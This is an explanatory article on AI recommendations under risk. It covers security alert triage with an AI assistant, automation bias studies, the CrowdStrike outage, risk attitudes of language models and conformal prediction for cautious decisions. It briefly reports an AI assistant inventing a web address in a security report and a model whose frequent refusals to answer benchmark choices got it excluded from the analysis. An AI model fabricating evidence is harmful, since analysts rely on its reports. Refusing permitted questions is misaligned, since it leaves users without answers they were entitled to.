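Suppose a center gets 10,000 alerts a day, and 10 of them come from real intrusions. An AI tool correctly classifies 99% of both harmless and real alerts. Each day, it closes about 9,890 harmless alerts and leaves analysts the other 100, plus an average of 9.9 of the 10 real ones. Analysts examine about 110 alerts a day instead of 10,000, but the tool closes an alert from a real intrusion about once every ten days.

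The table compares this tool with a program that closes every alert and with a more cautious tool that correctly classifies 99.9% of real alerts but only 95% of harmless ones.

| | Accuracy | Alerts left for analysts each day | Intrusions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 99.9% | 0 | 10 a day |
| The 99% tool | 99.0% | 110 | 1 in 10 days |
| The cautious tool | 95.0% | 510 | 1 in 100 days |

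The option that misses the fewest intrusions is also the least accurate, and the most accurate option is useless. Harmless alerts outnumber real ones 999 to 1, so accuracy mostly reflects how an option handles the harmless ones.

Whether one missed intrusion in ten days is acceptable depends on what analysts would do without the tool. Examining 10,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take 208 analysts a full eight-hour shift. A center with 20 analysts could examine 960, and if it picked them at random, it would miss about nine of the ten intrusions every day. Real centers do better because they start with the alerts that look most serious. But overloaded analysts also take shortcuts, such as suppressing whole categories of alert, and skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations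 Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

Checking the tool's work by hand is expensive because only about one in 98,900 of the alerts it closes is a real intrusion. If a ten-minute check costs $10, checking every alert the tool closes in ten days would cost about $989,000 and find one intrusion at best. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. Checking every closed alert would therefore save money on average only if more than about one in five missed intrusions led to a breach of that size. Random spot checks of 100 closed alerts a day would find a missed intrusion only about once every 2.7 years.

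The cautious tool is a cheaper way to catch more intrusions. It leaves analysts 400 more alerts a day, at a cost of about $4,000 a day, and catches nine more intrusions every 100 days, so each extra intrusion caught costs about $44,000. A center that one breach could ruin would pay more than these averages suggest, for the same reason a hospital might choose by CVaR. But only one in 51 of the alerts the cautious tool leaves is real, compared with one in 11 for the 99% tool, so analysts may start dismissing them the way doctors dismiss drug warnings.

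These figures depend heavily on how common intrusions are. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured alerts in a working center in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. According to Ndichu and colleagues, only about 0.01% of the daily alerts there were linked to true attacks, a tenth of the rate in the example. By contrast, 11 of the 93 employee-reported emails in the Microsoft study were malicious. If a 99% tool screened that mix, about one in 740 of the emails it closed would be malicious. The tool would be just as accurate as in the example, but each closure would be over 130 times as likely to be a mistake.

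The 99% is also an average over many kinds of attack. If the tool misses 1% of intrusions because it never recognizes one rare technique, an attacker who uses that technique will get past it every time. Attackers can look for whatever the tool ignores, a problem that doesn't arise with medical scans because patients don't choose their illnesses.

### An AI companion in a university's center

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how analysts use such a system on real alerts. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security center for 14 months and built an AI assistant, the Companion, around the job as they learned it. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues, who could choose whether to use it on each alert. The researchers compared the Companion's draft reports with the reports analysts filed for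 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

A typical investigation has five steps:

1. The Companion reads the alert that the analyst has chosen.
2. It looks up the suspicious outside address in threat-intelligence services, which keep records of known attackers.
3. It searches the center's logs for the computer that contacted that address.
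4. It traces the computer to a registered device and its owner.
5. It drafts a report with a verdict, a recommended action and the supporting evidence.

A language model selects what to look up next based on earlier results. The Companion can read the center's systems but can't change them, so only the analyst can close an alert.

Analysts used the Companion's text, in whole or in part, in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%). They kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%). The researchers' counts imply the following pattern:

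| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst was less alarmed | Analyst was more alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | |

When analysts changed a verdict, they made it less alarming 34 times out of 36, often with good reason. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as harmless came from one rule, which detects a type of encrypted tunnel to the outside. The analysts knew that students at this university often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but the Companion lacked this information. In seven cases, the analyst judged an alert harmless after the Companion had labeled it malicious. Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error by the Companion, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's background notes as one found on the computer. They considered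 the other six debatable. Still, an intruder could use the same kind of tunnel as a student, and an analyst who has closed 15 such alerts will probably close the next one.

The first row matters most for a tool that closes alerts, but it provides little evidence. Analysts accepted all 38 verdicts of "harmless". If one alert in 1,000 is real, 38 alerts would contain 0.04 intrusions on average, so these probably included none. We therefore can't tell from the study whether analysts would notice if the Companion called a real intrusion harmless. Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the accuracy of both the Companion and the analysts is unknown. The analysts also saw the draft before reaching their own verdict, so we can't calculate their reliance as Guo and colleagues define it.

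### What the analysts checked

At first the analysts barely used the Companion. It reported its search results as text, and they weren't willing to put their names to claims that a language model might have invented. One analyst repeated every search by hand. After four weeks, the researchers had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the language model could not fake. The share of the center's alerts handled by the Companion rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. There were other changes in between, including a new report layout, but analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports that followed.

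A screenshot proves that a search took place and shows what it returned, but not which searches the Companion failed to run or whether the verdict follows from the results. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details. An analyst who checks only the evidence shown won't notice a missing detail.

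Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 alerts. In one of those messages, an analyst asked where a web address in the Companion's report had come from and learned that it was invented. In 12 other cases, analysts filled in details such as a device's owner because the Companion's searches had found nothing. They deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports. An analyst with local knowledge may have been right to do so, but a colleague who later read the report would not know that the Companion had flagged any uncertainty.

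Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions to suit their habits. Drafts produced under an analyst's own instructions went into the final reports almost unchanged, with a median text similarity of 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign of growing trust. It could equally mean that the drafts looked more like the reports those analysts would have written anyway, which would make them quicker to approve whether or not they were correct.

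The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time. All three said it saved them time, and by the end one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The estimate is weak because it rests largely on what the analysts said, and because one of them estimated 8 minutes for a routine alert without the Companion but then took a median of 20.6 minutes with it, including interruptions.

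### What practitioners say and what they do

Security staff sound much warier in interviews. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for routine work such as writing reports and summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. Interviewees rated over-reliance highest of the five risks presented to them, mainly because it could let a real attack through. A majority also wanted models to err on the side of false alarms, as the cautious tool does.

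One manager predicted how over-reliance might develop. Staff find that the model works well, so they skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to hand over. A few interviewees admitted that they already sometimes failed to check a model's output.

Some organizations had also gone further than most interviewees thought wise. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said it used a language model to help handle "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. One analyst defended automatic responses, arguing that delay is riskier than error because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument doesn't extend to closing alerts, because when the center closes an alert about a real intrusion, there is no locked-out user to complain.

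Nearly all interviewees mentioned connecting the model to their organization's own records as a safeguard to reduce invented answers, but only one reported doing it.

Records of what analysts type into a language model show how they use it without relying on self-reports. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, typically what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decision themselves. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analyzed the data, likewise said the analysts left judgment calls to people.

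The 4% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. GPT-4 had no access to the center's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the information to reach a verdict. Analysts may have avoided asking for one because they knew this. They could also get a verdict without asking for it. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4's answer often included what the command's author probably intended and whether anything looked suspicious.

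A few eSentire analysts stopped using the model soon after it made errors, one after two wrong answers in a row. Others saw errors and kept using it for months. Most of the analysts who stopped early had shown no sign of frustration, so algorithm aversion explains only some of the low use.

The interviews and the two sets of records suggest that analysts' behavior depends more on whether the AI can access the evidence than on their attitudes toward it. The eSentire analysts rarely asked for verdicts from a model that had no access to the evidence. The university analysts used a system that searched their logs and gave a verdict with every draft, and they kept two thirds of those verdicts. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change over six months in a multinational company's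 security operations center, where staff moved from skepticism to regular use of AI tools that they had helped design. Those tools did supporting work, such as writing database queries and tracing the causes of incidents.

### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

None of these studies recorded what analysts would have decided without AI. Kahn and colleagues' experiment with West Point cadets and young members of the public recorded participants' own answers before they got any advice. Participants judged whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with parts of the image hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

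The cadets took part in 2025. For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used answers from a 2022 survey in nine countries, limited to people aged 25 or under with some university education. The main results cover the five easier aircraft, in rounds where the advice came from the AI:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
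| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The percentages in the table are instead shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

The last row probably overstates how often both groups refused good advice. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the experiment's design would have given the cadets only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the table covers 516. The "rejections" therefore seem to include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change.

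Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain why cadets resisted wrong advice better. Cadets were also less convinced than the public that AI is more accurate than people. But the two surveys were three years apart, chatbots became common in between, and the cadets were much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. Cadets changed their answers about equally often whether the advice came from an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%).

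A security analyst would find it harder to stay alert than the cadets did, because the experiment's AI was wrong about half the time, while the 99% tool is wrong about one closed alert in 98,900. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies.

### One update, eight million crashes

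An analyst who wrongly closes an alert puts one organization at risk, while a security vendor's software mistake can harm thousands at once, as CrowdStrike's did on July 19, 2024. That incident was not a case of bad AI advice, because nobody received a recommendation and the faulty file was separate from the company's AI detection.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of file with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first files accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The July file required a specific value there, so the sensor tried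 to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

The file was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Several earlier files of the same type had worked without trouble. More tests like the original ones would not have caught the fault, because none of them could trigger it.

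Cautious customers had less protection than they may have thought. CrowdStrike already let them run a sensor one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would encounter any new bugs first. But that setting applied only to the sensor's own code, and the files describing attacks still went out to everyone at once.

After the failure, CrowdStrike began sending such files to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, pausing after each stage to look for problems. Customers can now choose where and when the files go, and subscribe to notes about what each one changes. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million. But a customer who delays a file by a day goes without its protection against new attacks for that day. A company could reduce both risks by updating a few of its less important machines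 immediately and the rest some hours later.

A faulty update to an AI tool that closes alerts could also affect every customer's center at once, and the failure would be much harder to notice. Crashed computers made CrowdStrike's mistake obvious within minutes. If an update caused a tool to close every alert from one kind of attack, analysts would see only a slightly shorter list. A gradual rollout would not reveal the problem unless someone looked for missed attacks in the first centers to get the update. One way to look is to stage harmless imitation attacks after each update to see whether the tool leaves the resulting alerts open.

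## Whose attitude to risk a recommendation carries

The 99% tool and the cautious tool in the security example could be the same program, which estimates the chance that each alert is real and closes the alert if that chance is below a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the program would leave more alerts for the analysts and miss fewer intrusions. This would change how much risk the program accepts, but not its estimates.

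Most recommendations combine a forecast with a choice about how much risk to accept. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that the forecast should be neutral but the choice can't be. Users can check a forecast against the facts, but there is no "right" attitude to risk, so the choice has to match the attitude of whoever is deciding.

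A system's attitude to risk can differ from its user's because the designer may not know who will use it, or may be designing it for a group whose members disagree. The system may also copy decisions that other people made in different circumstances. Paté-Cornell writes that patients can seldom find out which preferences guided a medical recommendation, and that most people may not realise it contains any. A doctor's advice carries an attitude to risk too, but the patient can ask about it or see another doctor.

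### One forecast, two good decisions

Two savers receive the same AI forecast for the coming year, and both believe it. One fund is certain to gain $4,000. The other has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or nothing, so it gains $5,000 on average.

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, U(x), which gives the value the person places on a gain of x. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, so the curve bends. Paté-Cornell measures the bend with a formula that Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed separately in the 1960s:

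risk aversion = −U″(x)/U′(x)

U′(x) is the value of one more dollar, and U″(x) is the rate at which that value changes as the gain grows. The measure is zero for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, and higher for people who dislike risk more.

A convenient example is U(x) = −e^(−ax), where the measure equals a at every level of gain. With gains in thousands of dollars, suppose a is 0.05 for the bolder saver and 0.1 for the more cautious one. Each saver's certainty equivalent, c, is the sure gain that is exactly as good to them as the risky fund. Setting U(c) equal to the average of U(0) and U(10) gives:

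c = −(1/a) × ln(½ + ½e^(−10a))

The bolder saver values the risky fund as much as a certain payment of about $4,380, and so should choose the fund. The more cautious saver values it at only about $3,800, and so should take the certain $4,000. Both understand the forecast, but they have different attitudes to risk.

If a program recommended the safe fund to both savers, following it would cost the bolder saver the equivalent of $380. If it recommended the risky fund to both, following it would cost the more cautious saver $200. Improving the forecast would not reduce these losses, because the forecast is already correct.

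### A patient who declined surgery

Paté-Cornell describes a patient whose mammogram was negative apart from a minor imaging problem. A needle biopsy was also negative, but the image was still slightly fuzzy, and an AI system recommended a surgical biopsy. Its advice was risk-averse, to protect patients, and apparently based on the risk in the general population. The patient was less risk-averse. She knew her own health and family history, and she worried about infection and a painful recovery. She declined after getting a second medical opinion. Twenty-five years later she was free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell concludes that her decision "turned out to be the right one".

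The patient's decision to decline may well have been right, but the outcome is weak evidence for that. According to *BI-RADS 3*, radiologists call a finding on a mammogram "probably benign" when the chance of cancer is 2% or less. If this patient's chance was 2%, 98 of every 100 women in her position would have had no cancer, whether or not declining was wise. Even if it was 20%, which is dangerously high, 80 of them would have had no cancer.

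A better test compares the chance of cancer with the highest chance the patient would accept without surgery. McLaughlin and Spiess's formula for the radiologist also applies here. Suppose the system's designers considered a missed cancer 49 times as bad as needless surgery, while the patient considered it 19 times as bad. The system should then recommend surgery when the chance of cancer is above 2%, but the patient should accept it only above 5%. At 3%, the system should recommend surgery and the patient should refuse it, because she and the designers weigh the two errors differently.

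(These cut-offs combine a person's view of how bad each outcome is with their attitude to risk. The cut-off alone can't show how much comes from each.)

Doctors have no agreed threshold for recommending a biopsy. *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* notes that little is known about the best cut-off, and that about 75% of breast biopsies find something benign. Women also disagree when given the same odds. In *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, 25 of the 35 women interviewed preferred watchful waiting to an immediate referral. When the researchers raised the chance of cancer after a period of waiting to 18%, ten still preferred to wait.

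Paté-Cornell's case doesn't isolate the patient's attitude to risk, because she also had information that the system lacked. Her family history and the second opinion may have lowered her estimate of the chance of cancer. If so, a system with the same information might have advised against surgery even with its cautious cut-off.

### Pension advice from two models

An experiment in South Korea shows how people can take on the level of risk in an AI system's recommendations. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 employees aged 35 to 55 to divide an imaginary pension among 11 investment products. All had real workplace pensions and bore the investment risk themselves. Each participant chose a portfolio, saw one recommended by AI, and could then revise their choice. A simulation of the final portfolio's returns determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won, roughly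 $20.

The researchers had given two OpenAI models the same table of products. GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a conservative one. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios, chosen at random, without learning which model had produced it. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation.

The first three rows of the table below follow from the recommended portfolios and the product data. The last two show what a year in each portfolio would be worth to the two savers if they had $100,000 to invest and returns were normally distributed, as in the simulation. With such returns, the certainty equivalent is the average gain minus *a*/2 times the variance.

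| | Aggressive portfolio | Conservative portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Share in high-risk products | 60% | 20% |
| Expected yearly return | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| Worth to the bolder saver | $3,700 | $2,600 |
| Worth to the more cautious saver | $1,400 | $2,300 |

Each portfolio is the better choice for one of the savers. But the researchers assigned the portfolios at random, so the advice did not depend on how much risk a participant wanted.

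About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically covering about half the distance. People who saw the aggressive portfolio ended with an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher than people who saw the conservative one, and with volatility 2.1 points higher. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios (95% confidence interval, 30% to 43%). The explanations made no detectable difference.

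Choi and colleagues found that the advice changed how much risk people took, but they detected no difference between the two groups in the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by volatility. That isn't surprising, because the recommended portfolios had similar ratios, about 0.54 for the aggressive one and 0.61 for the conservative one. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether AI advice makes pensions better or worse in general.

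Many participants misjudged how their own portfolio compared with the recommendation, although they could see the risk and return of every product. Afterwards, 27% believed their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%.

Chance also affects the level of risk a person is offered. Choi and colleagues put the same request to each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. Someone who asks once could get a different portfolio from another person who made the same request.

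### How much risk language models accept

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, measured the attitudes of nine newer models with choices like the savers'. Each model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of a higher or lower payoff. The researchers varied the sure amount to find the model's certainty equivalent (CE), and compared this with the gamble's expected value (EV):

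risk premium = (CE − EV)/EV

A negative premium means the model gives up some of the average payoff for certainty. The premium is −12% for the bolder saver and −24% for the more cautious one.

In realistic scenarios about matters such as farming, medicine and transport, most models were close to risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly chose the option with the higher average. The main exception was Claude Opus 5, which had a premium below −20% in six of the 13 scenarios and was most cautious when the choice concerned an AI's own autonomy or influence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in one scenario, where they managed a teachers' pension fund.

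Several models became more cautious as the sums grew:

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0 | About −8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About −5% | About −15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About −10% | About −24% |

A fund manager who tested one of the last four models on small sums would therefore get more cautious advice on large sums than expected. Some models' attitude to risk also depended on who would receive the tokens. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when the tokens were its own and 7.98 when they were for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such difference.

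Opus 5's answers also depended more on how the researchers presented the choice. Its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens according to whether it saw the possible sure amounts together or one at a time, while the three other models in that test didn't shift at all. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

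Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion, but their data suggest the wording often caused them. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Risk neutrality is itself an attitude to risk. A risk-neutral model would recommend the risky fund to both savers, which is bad advice for the more cautious one. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models tend towards neutrality because they calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one, with less regard for the setting. In the pension scenario, the choice was between a certain return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 wrote in one answer that the gamble had the higher average return, but that the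 fund owed teachers fixed pensions, so a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good. That is a sound reason for caution, though a model's written explanation may not reflect how it made the choice.

The benchmark used only even odds, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that is risk-neutral about a coin toss may not be risk-neutral about a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, so we can infer little from these results about how models treat rare, severe losses.

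*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), by Sun, Min and colleagues, separates the forecast from the choice more directly. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. In each task, they both rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how to act. The researchers compared choices made at the same rating to distinguish participants who rated the danger lower from those who accepted more of it.

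The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered near the middle. If this is true of other models and tasks, people at either extreme can't get suitable advice just by switching models. Five of the models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money, so a hospital can't assume that a model's attitude to risk in one task will hold in another.

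### Letting users choose the level of risk

Paté-Cornell wants makers to disclose the attitude to risk built into their systems and, where possible, let users adjust it. She gives the example of a knob that lets passengers in a self-driving car set how much risk they will accept. Most people have to accept a system as it is, but users can sometimes influence its design. The owner and skipper of the yacht that won the America's Cup for New Zealand in 2024, for example, helped to design its AI from the beginning.

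Simple controls over attitude to risk are easy to build. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives seven alternative instructions for language models, ranging from an absolute preference for certainty to an absolute preference for the greatest possible gain. Other algorithms take a level of risk as a numerical input. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán suggest a menu of ready-made assistants with published track records. Someone choosing a travel assistant could compare how many flights each version's users missed and how long they waited in airports, which would be more informative than labels such as "cautious" and "bold".

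People may not have a single, steady risk attitude to enter. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both decisions involve giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, which people refuse to do in the first and agree to do in the second. No utility function allows both answers, so the Arrow-Pratt measure can't describe people who give both.

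Different measures of risk preference also show low agreement with one another, according to *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examined 358 measures covering 579,114 people. Reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, was an estimated 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks, but 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A system that set its attitude to risk by having users play a few lottery games would therefore be relying on mostly random differences.

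Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend broad categories and separate settings for different parts of life, since someone who risks missing flights may be careful with a pension. A rough setting will sometimes be wrong, but so will a fixed setting that the maker chose without knowing the user.

A harder problem is that the person who chooses the setting may not bear the loss. A passenger who turns the car's knob towards speed also endangers cyclists. A security analyst who lets a tool close more alerts saves time, but the company bears the loss from any intrusion the tool misses. In such cases the people who bear the risk, or a regulator acting for them, should at least set limits on the user's choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the possibility that taking too much risk on someone's behalf is worse than taking too little, which would favour cautious defaults. But the AI in the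 biopsy case was cautious, and its advice would have put the patient through surgery she didn't want.

A setting could also shift blame to the user. Paté-Cornell warns of liability problems if a car crashes while set to a high tolerance for risk. The maker could blame the passenger for choosing the danger, even if a faulty sensor caused the crash. Fear of blame could also make the setting useless. A doctor worried about being sued, like the radiologist who orders another scan, might choose the most cautious setting for every patient, and the advice would then reflect the doctor's legal risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that makers state in advance which responsibilities they will accept.

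The maker of the biopsy system could avoid some of these problems by publishing a fixed cut-off instead of making it adjustable. A patient who learns that the system recommends surgery above a 2% chance of cancer, and that her own chance is 3%, can decide whether 3% is too high for her. She can disagree with the recommendation without knowing her Arrow-Pratt measure or having anyone adjust the system.

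## Recommendations computed for a cautious user

A patient who knows the biopsy system's cut-off has to adjust for its caution herself, but a program can take the user's attitude to risk as an input. The user states how good or bad each outcome would be and how often they could accept a result below the program's stated minimum, and the program uses both answers to recommend an action.

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. An AI model gives a 90% chance that the cause is benign, a 7% chance of an infection and a 3% chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. The doctor can discharge the patient or order more tests. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the patient.

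| | Benign (90%) | Infection (7%) | Embolism (3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 10 | 2 | −100 | 6.14 |
| Further testing | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.04 |

Discharge has the slightly higher average, so a program that maximized the average would send the patient home.

### From past cases to a prediction set

A more cautious program can start from a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets from the output of any model. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) describes the split version, which keeps some past cases out of the model's training and uses them to measure how wrong the model tends to be. With 99 such cases, it works like this:

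1. Score each past patient. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the patient's true condition, so a high score means a bad miss.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.96.
3. For a new patient, list every condition that would score 0.96 or less. These are the conditions to which the model gives a probability of at least 4%.

The patient's 95% set is therefore "benign or infection". For a 90% set, the cut-off would be the 90th smallest score. If that score were 0.80, the set would contain only "benign".

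The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and so has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model produces longer sets. The method assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The 95% is an average over patients and over the groups of past cases a hospital might have drawn. A hospital has only one such group, so its sets may contain the true condition less than 95% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases because the usual guarantee holds for a group of any size. With only 19 past patients, the cut-off for a 95% set is the highest score among them, and there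 is a 14% chance that the hospital's sets will contain the true condition less than 90% of the time. With 99 patients, the chance is about 2.5%.

### Choosing by the worst case in the set

Once the doctor has a set, a simple rule is to choose the action whose worst result among the listed conditions is best. With the 95% set, the worst result is 2 for discharge and 6 for testing, so the doctor orders tests. With the 90% set, the worst result is 10 for discharge and 6 for testing, so the doctor discharges the patient.

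Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that this rule costs nothing to a user who wants the highest value at risk (here, the result that is met or bettered with a chosen probability), provided that the set suits the decision. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof for a single patient whose odds are known:

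- Suppose a set contains the true condition with 95% probability. Whatever an action's worst result within that set, the patient will do at least that well 95% of the time. The set therefore never promises more than the action's value at risk.
- Now start from an action's value at risk and list every condition under which the action does at least that well. By definition, those conditions have a total probability of at least 95%, and the worst result among them is no lower than the value at risk.

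The best set therefore guarantees exactly the best possible value at risk. A doctor who wants to maximize value at risk needs only the set, but one who wants the best average outcome also needs the probabilities. For example, the set "benign or infection" doesn't show that the benign cause is about 13 times as likely as infection.

A set that suits the decision may be a poor list of diagnoses. Suppose another patient has an 85% chance of a benign cause, 6% of an infection and 9% of an embolism, and the doctor wants 90% coverage. With the set "benign or infection", the highest worst-case value is 6, from testing. With any set that includes an embolism, it is only 5. The best set therefore leaves out the embolism, which is more likely and far more dangerous than the infection. The recommendation to test is still sensible, but a doctor who read the set as the list of conditions to consider would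 be badly misled.

### The algorithm and its tests

In practice, nobody knows each patient's true odds. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), starts from a model's estimates and corrects them using past cases. It sets a coverage level for each patient, with a target average of 95%.

For the first patient, the program can promise a value of 10 at any coverage up to 90%, 6 at coverage up to 97%, and 5 at full coverage. RAC puts a price β on coverage and gives each patient the coverage t with the highest total:

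(value promised at coverage t) + β × t

When the weight on coverage is below 50, this patient's total is highest at 90% coverage, and RAC recommends discharge. Above 50, the total is highest at full coverage, and RAC recommends testing. RAC never gives this patient the set "benign or infection". It uses past cases, with a small correction for the new case, to find the lowest weight at which the sets contain the true condition at least 95% of the time.

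Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The program could recommend no action, antibiotics, quarantine or additional testing. A table drawn up with help from an AI gave each result a value from 0 to 10. When the program maximized the average value, it recommended no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With RAC at 98% coverage, this share fell below 10%, and the average value fell by less than 5%. In a second test, the program recommended films. RAC at 95% coverage made 75% fewer recommendations of films the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and the average value fell by 15%.

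Some of this safety comes from ordering a lot of tests. With the values in Kiyani and colleagues' table, additional testing has the best worst case for every set of two or more conditions. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, repeated the X-ray experiment at 95% coverage, and RAC's sets contained an average of 3.25 of the four conditions. If the repeat experiment used the same values, RAC must have recommended more tests for at least three quarters of the patients.

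### The danger left out of the set

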